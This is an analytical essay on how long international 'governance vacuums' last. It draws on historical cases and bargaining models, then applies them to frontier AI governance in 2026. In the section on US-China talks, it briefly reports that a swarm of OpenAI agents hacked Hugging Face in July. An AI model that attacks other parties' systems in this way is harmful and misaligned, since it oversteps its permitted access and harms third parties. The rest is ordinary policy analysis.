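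Adding Moser and Rose's 28 months to Mazzega's 53 gives 81 months from the start of talks to binding law. This sum is rough because it combines trade deals with environmental treaties. It happens to be close to the 79 months for exchange rates, but it is less than half the estimated median of 171 months for legal force. Much of the difference arises because researchers who study negotiations count from when governments announce talks, which can be years after the old rule failed.

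## Why do some vacuums end sooner than others?

Four of the vacuums closed within 39 months, and in all four the main actors could follow a new rule without waiting for a new treaty. The two in which a treaty created the new practice, the gold value of currencies and European radio, each lasted more than ten years. A world war accounts for part of that difference. Most of the rest depends on how much the lack of a rule harmed the main actors, and on whether any of them could start a new practice without everyone else's consent.

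### How the vacuums ended

| Vacuum | How it ended | Months to settled practice |
|---|---|---|
| US radio | A legislature acts | 11–28 |
| Exchange rates | Practice settles and law follows | 19 |
| OPEC's single price | One actor imposes a rule | 22–31 |
| Oil pricing method | Practice settles and no law follows | 27–39 |
| European radio | War clears the field, then a conference agrees | 126 |
| Gold value of currencies | War clears the field, then a small group agrees and the rest ratify | 183 |

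Agreement within a small group is more common than the table suggests, because it more often explains how governments wrote their texts than how practice settled. French and American officials worked out the new wording on exchange rates before the Rambouillet summit, and the other IMF members ratified the resulting text. American and British officials had drafted the main plans for Bretton Woods before the 44 delegations met. The North American radio agreement of 1950 likewise was possible only after the United States and Cuba settled their dispute.

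War made new rules easier to agree on by removing those who might have objected. By 1944 exchange controls covered most of the world, so few governments had a freely moving currency to defend. In 1948 Germany had no government to argue for its old radio frequencies. But the war had also caused much of the delay, and victory did not produce new rules by itself. *Oil and Order (2021)* warns against the idea that governments built the postwar order at a single moment. The first par values and Europe's change of frequencies both came well after the fighting stopped.

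Oran Young, in a special issue of *International Organization* (1982), divided orders into spontaneous, negotiated and imposed ones. Floating currencies and formula pricing for oil were spontaneous, while Bretton Woods and the European radio plan were negotiated. OPEC's price of October 1981 is harder to classify. Every member accepted $34 a barrel at a meeting, but Saudi Arabia had been taking customers from any member that charged more. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, would call this an imposed order, meaning one that members agree to within limits set by the powerful.

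### Waiting for the other side to give in

Everyone in a field may want a rule and still go years without one, because each side hopes to get the version it prefers. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) studies this problem within countries. A government runs a deficit it cannot sustain, and everyone knows taxes must rise, but each group hopes another will pay. The groups are in a "war of attrition", a term from biology for a fight between two animals that lasts until one gives up.

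The same reasoning applies to two countries that need a common rule. Suppose that each loses c for every month without one, and that the country that gets its way ends up better off than the country that gives in by an amount g. If country A waits another month, it pays c. It also has some chance, h, that country B will give in that month, which would be worth g. Waiting is worthwhile if h × g is more than c, and giving in is better if it is less. A is undecided only when the two are equal, so that

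h = c/g

B faces the same choice, so each gives in at a rate of c/g a month. Either concession ends the contest, which makes the combined rate 2c/g and the expected wait

T = g/2c

If g is 40 and c is 1, each country has a 2.5 percent chance per month of giving in. The chance that either does is about 5 percent per month, so the expected wait is 20 months.

The value of g depends on how unequal the terms are. Say the new rule brings a total burden of 100, and the loser must carry 70 of it while the winner carries 30. The difference is 40. Other splits give other waits:

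| Loser's and winner's shares | g | Expected wait if c = 1 | Expected wait if c = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | None | None |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 70 and 30 | 40 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 90 and 10 | 80 | 40 months | 80 months |

These are averages, and individual contests vary widely. When the expected wait is 20 months, a quarter of contests end within 6 months and half within 14, but a quarter last more than 27 months and one in twenty lasts more than five years. Two disputes with the same stakes could therefore produce vacuums of very different lengths by chance alone.

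The simple version treats the two sides as identical and doesn't explain why neither knows what the other will do. In Alesina and Drazen's fuller version, each side knows how much it loses by waiting but not how much its rival loses. As months pass without a concession, each side infers that its rival is better able to hold out than it might have been, and the side that loses more by waiting eventually gives in. If both knew from the start which side that was, it would give in at once, because it would gain nothing by holding out.

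Alesina and Drazen support this with several national crises. The programme with which Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French franc in 1926 closely resembled the one he had tried in 1924, and Israel's successful plan of July 1985 contained many measures that its government had earlier rejected. The difference in both cases was that some opponents could no longer resist. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006), a later study of many countries, found that governments were more likely to stabilise during a crisis, soon after taking office, or with a large majority. A new government with a majority can force its terms on the losers, but most international fields have no such authority. Among the twelve vacuums, only US radio had a legislature that could do this.

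### What the cases show about the cost of waiting

Nobody can observe g or c directly, so an analyst can choose values that fit a vacuum of any length. The North American radio agreement took 20 months to reach, which matches the worked example only by coincidence. A fairer test is whether vacuums closed soon after waiting became more harmful to the parties and stayed open where it did them little harm.

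The period in 1979–81 when OPEC had no agreed price fits the model best. Holding out cost the other members little while buyers were desperate for oil, but steadily more once demand fell and Saudi Arabia undersold them. Two attempts at a settlement failed first, much as earlier attempts had failed in France and Israel. However, Saudi Arabia, the winner, also had to move its price, and the model does not allow for such a compromise.

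The exchange-rate vacuum shows both effects within a few years. Governments spent more than a year defending the Smithsonian parities. After European governments closed their currency markets on 1 March 1973, every day without a decision held up trade and payments, and ministers accepted floating after fifteen days. Banks and traders could carry on under floating rates without a legal text, which made the text easy to put off, and the argument over it went on for another 34 months.

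American broadcasting followed a similar course. The House and the Senate had passed different radio bills by July 1926, but had little pressure to reconcile them while most stations kept their existing frequencies. They reconciled the bills after a winter rush of stations onto the better frequencies had spoiled reception there.

In the 1930s, governments that had benefited from leaving the gold standard lost little by waiting for new rules, or even gained. A government that gains from having no rule has no reason to give in, and the United States is in a similar position over WTO appeals. Milner and Voeten (2024) argue in *International regime uncertainty* that bargaining is also more likely to fail when it is unclear which principles will replace the present ones. Some WTO reform proposals would restore appeals and others would abolish them, so members have yet to agree on whether there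 should be appeals at all.

Interim arrangements reduce the cost of waiting, and in the table above, halving that cost doubles the wait. Alesina and Drazen similarly argue that indexation, which raises wages and other payments in line with prices, makes inflation easier to live with and so delays the policies that would end it. Keeping to the expired radio terms may likewise have made the US Senate's long delay easier for Canada and the United States to bear. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people have more reason to set up an interim arrangement when they expect a long wait. Such an arrangement also prevents damage in the meantime, so a longer wait for a treaty is not always a loss.

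The model fits the oil pricing vacuum of 1985–88 poorly. That vacuum ended without negotiation, as each exporter switched from netback pricing to the formula when it suited its own sales. Exporters did not have to agree with their rivals on a new method, and none had to concede before the others could switch.

### Why lasting deals take longer to reach

Theorists used to think that concern for the future helps countries cooperate, because a country that expects to deal with its partners for decades has more to lose from cheating them today. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that the same concern can delay the deal. If a rule will last for thirty years, a country that gets a version more favorable to it will benefit for thirty years, so it has more reason to hold out.

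He models two states that must choose between two deals and then keep to the one they choose. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> − (x − y)])

Here x and y are what the two deals are worth to the first state each year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second state gets whatever remains. The two states' yearly losses while they have no deal are c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, and r is their discount rate. In Fearon's example x is 1, y is 0, both losses are 5 and r is 10 percent a year. The expected wait is one year, and the states have a 63 percent chance of reaching a deal within that time. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the expected wait is two years, and at 2 percent it is five. When both states have the same yearly losses, the formula is g/2c again, with g as the present value of having the better deal permanently.

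Fearon is cautious about how far this argument applies. The states in his model can choose between only two deals, while real negotiators can split the difference. In models where each side knows everything about the other and can make any offer, the two sides usually agree immediately. When some information is hidden, theorists have found that patience prolongs the bargaining in some cases but not in others.

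Governments have usually reached temporary arrangements much faster than lasting ones, which gives him some support. Finance ministers took four months to reach the Smithsonian Agreement and another four years to agree on the new Article IV. Some WTO members set up their interim appeals scheme within a year of the breakdown, but the full membership has not restored appeals after almost seven years. Patience may explain the difference, but so may the fact that interim deals tend to keep existing terms, which leaves less to argue about.

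Fearon's model also helps explain tin and coffee, which the war of attrition does not. If the parties expect nobody to keep a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. After the Tin Council's default, nobody could count on governments to back another stockpile, and coffee producers had lost the importers who policed their quotas. Fearon cites Arthur Stein, who put the coffee agreement among the arrangements that need policing and radio conventions among those that need only coordination. Fearon finds this division too sharp, since states must nearly always bargain first and enforce afterwards, but the importance of each problem does vary by field.

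Both fear of inspections and disputes over terms have held up arms control. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it expected the Americans to use them for spying. Reconnaissance satellites eased that problem in the 1960s, and negotiators then argued mainly over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. The present vacuum is more like the later stage. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's forces for years under New START, and the main obstacle now is disagreement over whether the limits should cover China.

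A deadline that people believe can make holding out riskier. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made their key concessions in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In talks over the following decades, governments learned that Congress might extend such authority, and they let three such deadlines pass during the Uruguay Round. Congress had a firm deadline of its own in 1927, because any radio bill it had not passed by 4 March would have died with that session. President Coolidge signed the Radio Act nine days before that deadline.

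A vacuum can also end sooner when a country holding out fears that the rest will go ahead without it. In Fearon's example, France and Germany hinted at forming their own free trade area when Britain slowed talks on the European single market. The threat works only on a country that would lose by staying out. Mexico left the North American radio talks in 1950 and later got a separate agreement with the United States. The WTO's interim scheme has kept growing without bringing the United States any closer to joining.

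### Who gets the rule they want

Krasner argued in 1991 that fights over communications rules are mostly about which workable rule to choose. Several frequency plans would each prevent interference, but they favour different countries, and he held that power decides between them. Fearon's model, when neither side knows the other's losses, leads to a similar result if power means having less to lose from going without a deal. Suppose that each year without a deal, each side loses between one and two times the yearly difference between getting its preferred rule and accepting its rival's, and both discount the future by 10 percent a year. By Fearon's formula, a side that loses twice that difference gives in immediately. A side that loses 1.5 times the difference would hold out for up to about four years, and one that loses 1.1 times would hold out for up to 17, though its rival has usually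 given in by then.

Power explains the terms of several settlements quite well. The United States got floating exchange rates legalized in 1976, and Saudi Arabia got a single oil price close to its own in 1981.

Differences in power explain the oil case of 1988 and the Cuban case less well. The pricing formula came from Mexico, not from Saudi Arabia, the largest exporter. Cuba was far weaker than the United States, yet it won enough concessions in the 1950 radio agreement to anger the owners of powerful American stations. Cuban transmitters could spoil reception in Florida, and the United States needed Cuba's consent to prevent this.

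Krasner found that governments made joint rules for the radio spectrum because no state could settle the matter alone. In areas such as cross-border broadcasting, stronger states could do as they liked without a common rule, and none emerged. Whether a strong state needs others' cooperation explains how long a vacuum lasts better than its relative strength does. A strong state that needs cooperation will push for a rule, while one that doesn't can leave the vacuum open, as the United States has done with WTO appeals.

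### Does a new order need a leader?

Charles Kindleberger, writing about the Depression, argued that a stable world economy depends on one dominant country willing to lead it. He thought the leader had to act, but Haggard and Simmons (1987) point out in *Theories of international regimes* that he did not think this required formal commitments or an international organisation.

The 1930s are his best case. Britain could no longer hold the monetary system together, and the United States was unwilling to. Bretton Woods followed once the United States was strong enough and willing. Later scholars turned the claim into a general theory that orders form when one country is dominant and decay when it declines. Their tests of the theory gave mixed results. Haggard and Simmons report that Krasner found the theory fitted trade patterns in 1820–1900 and 1945–60 but not in 1900–13, in 1919–39 or after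 1960.

Another difficulty for Kindleberger's theory is that leading actors opened many of the vacuums. The United States did so in money and trade disputes, and Saudi Arabia did so in oil. Both were strong enough to cause or prevent a change. Kindleberger, who treated willingness to lead as a separate condition, could answer that they were no longer willing. But if the only evidence that a country was unwilling is that the order collapsed, the theory can't be proved wrong.

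Keohane objected that a theory based on dominance does not explain the lags between a shift in power and a change in rules. He argued that states want shared rules because they make further deals easier to reach and give each government better information about the others. Members may therefore want to keep the rules even after the country that first supplied them has declined. In his summary in International Organization, he says only that leadership "may not be a necessary condition" for stable regimes.

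International rules can survive or spread without a leading power. Network operators kept using the same internet root after American oversight ended in 2016. Members of the interim WTO appeals scheme settle appeals among themselves without American help. Formula pricing for oil spread without a leader.

It is less clear that Keohane's argument explains how a new order starts after the old one has gone. In the same journal issue, Charles Lipson concluded from the history of trade that maintaining a regime follows a different logic from founding one. Existing habits kept the root in place and kept Canada and the United States on their old frequencies. The delegates in London in 1933 also had shared habits, but they could not agree on what to do with them. A leader seems to matter most when a new rule needs one country to pay more than its share at first, as the United States did after 1945,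 and least when each actor gains by copying what others already do.

### Change after shocks

*Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* (Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf, 2011) looks at timing more directly. It traces the main international energy organisations from 1950 to 2010 and finds periods of little change interrupted by periods of rapid innovation.

In their account, institutions change only when powerful states become strongly dissatisfied. The oil price serves as a rough measure of satisfaction. Exporters are satisfied when it is above the level of the past few years, and importers when it is below. If the dissatisfied states want the same solution, they reform the existing organisation. If they disagree, either they do nothing or some of them create a new one.

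This measure is useful because anyone can look up the price without knowing whether reform followed. A note in *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* uses it to argue against the idea that climate concerns drove recent changes in energy institutions, since those changes appeared only after oil prices had risen sharply. But Colgan and colleagues say they are interpreting one history, not testing hypotheses. They also study organisations, and a field can gain a new organisation without gaining the rule it lacks.

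Several vacuums closed after a shock. Ministers accepted floating during a currency crisis, and Congress acted after a winter of interference. The 1986 oil price collapse first pushed OPEC back to an official price, and exporters moved to formula pricing when that failed. The prediction about divided groups also holds up well. Mexico developed formula pricing outside OPEC, and dissatisfied WTO members set up a separate appeals scheme when they could not repair the old one.

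A shock is not enough to end a governance vacuum, as the coffee trade shows. The price collapse of 1989 was a disaster for exporters, but importing countries had no complaint because they were paying less. Tin producers were in much the same position after 1985. Colgan and colleagues expect this because they argue that the unhappiness of weak actors may change nothing.

### Did the late rules only ratify what the strongest actors were doing?

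Governments or legislatures adopted a text in six of the vacuums. In one of them, the text only recorded what the powerful had already decided to do, as people often suspect of conferences, and in two more this was partly true.

| Text | What the main actors were doing before it | Did the text ratify this? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Act, 1927 | Stations changed frequency and power as they liked | No |
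| Bretton Woods, 1944 | Most governments controlled currency dealings | No |
| European radio plan, 1948 | Some stations followed the plan of 1933 and others did not | No |
| North American radio agreement, 1950 | Canada, Mexico and the United States kept the expired terms, but Cuba did not | Largely |
| OPEC's $34 price, 1981 | Saudi Arabia charged $32 and others charged more | Largely |
| New Article IV, 1976 | The main currencies floated | Yes |

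The North American agreement and the OPEC price are only partial matches, because the agreement also made room for Cuba and the price required Saudi Arabia to change its position too.

In the other three cases the strong also had to change their behaviour. Many American stations had to move or close, stations across most of Europe had to change frequency, and the United States took on a lasting duty to supply gold at a fixed price. These texts changed practice as well as recording it, and all but the American statute took far longer to do so.

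The oil formula fits neither description, because no conference adopted it and the largest exporter took it up only after its preferred rule had failed.

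## Is frontier AI in a governance vacuum?

Strictly speaking, frontier AI is not in a governance vacuum in December 2026, because no international rule that its main actors expected each other to follow has broken down. They are still working out their first such rules.

There is a narrower argument that frontier AI is in a governance vacuum. In 2024 leading AI companies promised to hold back any model they could not make safe, and in February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave up its own version of that promise. If that promise was the field's central rule, the vacuum has lasted about nine months. Others would say there is no vacuum, because the European Union, China and the United States now have their own rules.

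### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park for the first summit on the safety of frontier AI. In the summit's declaration, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to study the risks together, but they did not promise to restrict any model. Three more summits followed, and each also produced a non-binding statement.

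| Summit | Date | Signatories | Did the United States and China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both |
| Seoul (ministers' statement) | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States only |
| Paris | February 2025 | About 60 countries | China only |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Both |

Britain and the United States declined to sign the text in Paris. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the meeting against excessive regulation.

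Both Washington and Beijing endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but by then the summits' focus had shifted away from safety. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the Paris hosts replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees thought the meeting was more like a trade show. India then emphasized spreading the benefits of AI among nations. Meanwhile, Britain and the United States had renamed the safety institutes they set up around the time of the Bletchley summit.

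The Paris summit does not mark a breakdown, because governments that declined to sign its statement did not break the earlier Bletchley declaration by doing so. That declaration committed governments to very little and, unlike the coffee quotas, set no limit that a government could exceed, whatever its companies built.

### What the companies promised

The nearest thing to a central rule came from the companies. On 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to test its models for severe risks, set a threshold above which those risks would be intolerable, and publish before the Paris summit a plan for staying below it. If a company could not keep a model below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy that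 model.

Each company chose its own threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored it. About a dozen had published plans by the spring of 2025. Some plans affected how companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, never signed the Seoul text.

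The promise to stop weakened first. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its plan to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The decision still drew criticism in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

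A promise to hold back a model, like a limit on a radio station's power, tends to last only while rivals also comply or someone enforces it.

Anthropic is a main actor and it acted openly, so its decision meets the usual test for repudiating a rule. But there may have been no order to break, since OpenAI had already written into its plan that its rivals might not hold back. The companies also still follow much of the Seoul text by testing their models and publishing safety plans. Using Krasner's distinction between rules and norms, a defender of the commitments could argue that the field lost its strictest rule but kept the norm behind it.

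### The treaty and the UN bodies

Governments have written one treaty on AI, and it requires little of frontier developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, which is not a member, signed that day along with the EU and Britain.

The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to take effect. Parties must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but may choose how. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties must report to one another at a conference, but no court decides whether they have breached the convention.

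The two UN bodies on AI have no power to bind anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and a global dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections, and Chesterman dates the panel's first meeting to July. Both bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Chesterman points out that states committed in the Compact to bring their digital laws into line with human rights, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect those rights.

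Participation in such efforts is also very uneven. A UN estimate from 2024, which Chesterman cites, found that only the G7 countries, all rich industrial democracies, took part in all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states took part in none. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN advisory body behind the estimate, so he is not a neutral observer of its work. But his overall judgment does not flatter the UN. He finds that international responses remain "overwhelmingly non-binding" and that states have made most of the binding law on their own.

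### National and regional law

That hard law now covers a good deal of what frontier developers sell.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation and, for the most capable models, safety tests, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
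| China's interim measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Lawful content and, for services that could sway public opinion, a security assessment and a registered algorithm | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan, which the company must follow, and reports of serious incidents | State attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
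| US federal framework of June 2026 | Companies that choose to take part | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | None in the order itself |
| US export controls | Companies that export controlled technology | A licence where the Commerce Department demands one | Commerce can block the export and penalise violations |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Stricter duties apply by default to any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

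California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes part of the Seoul promise legally binding. A large developer that publishes a safety plan must now follow it, but the company still decides what the plan contains and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

American federal policy has been much less steady. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report the training of the largest models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Earlier that month the Biden administration had adopted export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them.

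Worries about cyberattacks then led the government to intervene again. In June 2026 an executive order set up the voluntary framework for early access and explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

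The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model when it wants to, but it is weaker evidence that a rule exists. Chesterman notes that the benchmarking process is classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A developer can guess that a model with strong hacking abilities will attract attention, but has no published standard for what would get the model withdrawn.

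These separate laws might add up to an international order without a treaty, as formula pricing did for oil. The EU's rules may spread beyond Europe in a similar way, since a company that tests a model for Europe has little reason to release an untested version elsewhere.

So far, the three largest powers want different things. Chinese regulators are largely concerned with the content that services show the public, the EU wants documents and risk assessments, and Washington wants to examine systems early for security purposes. An American developer that follows European law has no reason to expect a Chinese rival to follow it in China.

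The laws also leave similar gaps. The European and Chinese rules apply mainly once a company offers a model to others, so they place fewer limits on models used only internally. California partly addresses this gap by asking large developers for summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU Act exempts military systems. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can keep running copies even if a regulator later orders the developer to withdraw the model.

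### Washington and Beijing

An international rule for frontier AI would have to include the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The present effort began in May 2026, when the idea of an official dialogue came up at Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing but was not formalised (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

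Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China confirmed both the next day.

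The two governments' versions, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on the date of the next exchange: "by November 2026" in the American one and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. They also use different names for the subject, since Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

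The September agreement commits both governments to talk and to set up the channel, but sets no penalty for doing neither. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. If agents did the same to a Chinese company, Washington might regard it as a national security incident or as a matter for the two companies. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

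Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel's merit is that the two sides only have to admit they share vulnerabilities and don't have to trust each other first. Past hotlines are less encouraging. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The plan also gives no role to AI companies, which would probably be the first to know something had gone wrong.

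People involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the Chinese side had hoped to get to such details in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account suggested that the two governments first agree on a scale of risks, since they could hardly coordinate if they disagreed about what a major risk was. They could then decide which incidents to report, how fast, and what would happen if a side failed to report one.

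Bessent's own list, given in a speech on 10 November, was softer. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is uncertain whether officials met separately for the November round. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and accounts of that day describe what the leaders discussed but don't mention a session for officials. Five days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

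The leaders settled little. Trump said they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A three-way summit with President Putin that day brought no new agreement on advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

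The most specific result concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave unclear which decisions this covers. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and finally launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first version but might be allowed under the last.

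Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It would bind at most two governments, and neither can easily inspect the other's command systems. Efforts to reach a wider agreement have also been discouraging. A group of government experts has met under a UN weapons convention since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, and Chesterman observes that states more able to deploy such weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

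The United States has found it easier to reach agreement with its partners. In November it joined eight of them in a pact to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The pact concerns access to the technology and doesn't set a safety standard for models.

### The Manchester Compact

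Britain wants to bring both powers into one agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

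The proposal binds nobody, and its means of enforcement have yet to be negotiated. Britain would also be asking others to accept principles that it has not yet put into a dedicated law of its own. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States, China and the EU. But it works by consensus, so the compact would need the support of an American president who had rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham's speech. Incident disclosure looks like the easiest part to agree on, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted the idea between themselves. Both governments would have to concede more to accept independent checks, since outsiders would have to examine models that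 each regards as a strategic asset.

### When would the clock start?

Four events have some claim to mark a breakdown.

| Possible start | Date | Months to 5 December 2026 | What ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order on reporting | 20 January 2025 | 22 | An American rule |
| United States and Britain decline to sign in Paris | 11 February 2025 | 21 | No rule |
| OpenAI lets its safeguards depend on its rivals' | April 2025 | 19 | One company's unconditional promise |
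| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | February 2026 | 9 | Another company's promise to stop on its own |

If a partial international order formed in 2023–24, the best date for its breakdown is February 2026, when a leading developer openly abandoned the order's strictest requirement. That commitment had been weakening since April 2025, so a careful estimate of the vacuum's length would be a range of 9 to 19 months. The revocation of Biden's executive order was a clearer break, but it left a gap only in US rules, as Hoover's loss of his powers over radio did in 1926.

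If, as some argue, national laws already fill the space, there is no start date for a vacuum, because regulation has been growing and no shared rule has lapsed. If frontier AI never had an international order, there is no breakdown date either. The wait for a first set of rules can still be measured, and the Bletchley summit is a reasonable starting point because governments first acknowledged together there that the problem was theirs to solve. That wait has lasted 37 months, but it measures the time spent getting a first set of rules rather than replacing an earlier one.

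Whether frontier AI is a case of first formation or of a weakened order depends largely on who the main actors are. Chesterman argues that private companies make most of the decisions that matter, including what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. If he is right, the Seoul commitments were an agreement among some of the main actors, and the weakening of those commitments should count as a breakdown. If the main actors are governments, no order has broken down, because governments never promised one another anything that would have stopped the development or release of a model.

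Chesterman would probably have reservations about either description. He says AI governance is "not a blank page" and compares it to a building going up without shared plans. The comparison fairly describes the overlapping summits, laws and UN bodies, and it is consistent with there being no central rule.

Frontier AI best fits the evidence for first formation, even when the companies' commitments are counted. Important Chinese developers never joined the Seoul commitments, each signatory set its own limits, and the promise to stop began to weaken within a year. Frontier AI therefore does not belong among the twelve vacuums, and their median length does not indicate how long its first rules should take.

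## How long could agreement on frontier AI take, and what would shorten it?

After a serious accident, governments could probably agree on a narrow rule for frontier AI, such as a duty to report incidents, in about half a year. A treaty that limits what developers may build would more likely take four to ten years, and governments might never agree on one. We can't tell from past vacuums where in that range AI will fall, because nearly all of them were gaps between an old rule and its replacement, and frontier AI has never had a rule to replace. They do give a sense of how much the technology could change during negotiations.

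### Months and doublings

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than a person does.

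If the horizon doubles every d months, a wait of T months contains T/d doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of

2<sup>T/d</sup>

METR's latest published estimate of d, from January 2026, is 130.8 days (4.3 months) for the period since 2023. Its earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2024, was about seven months.

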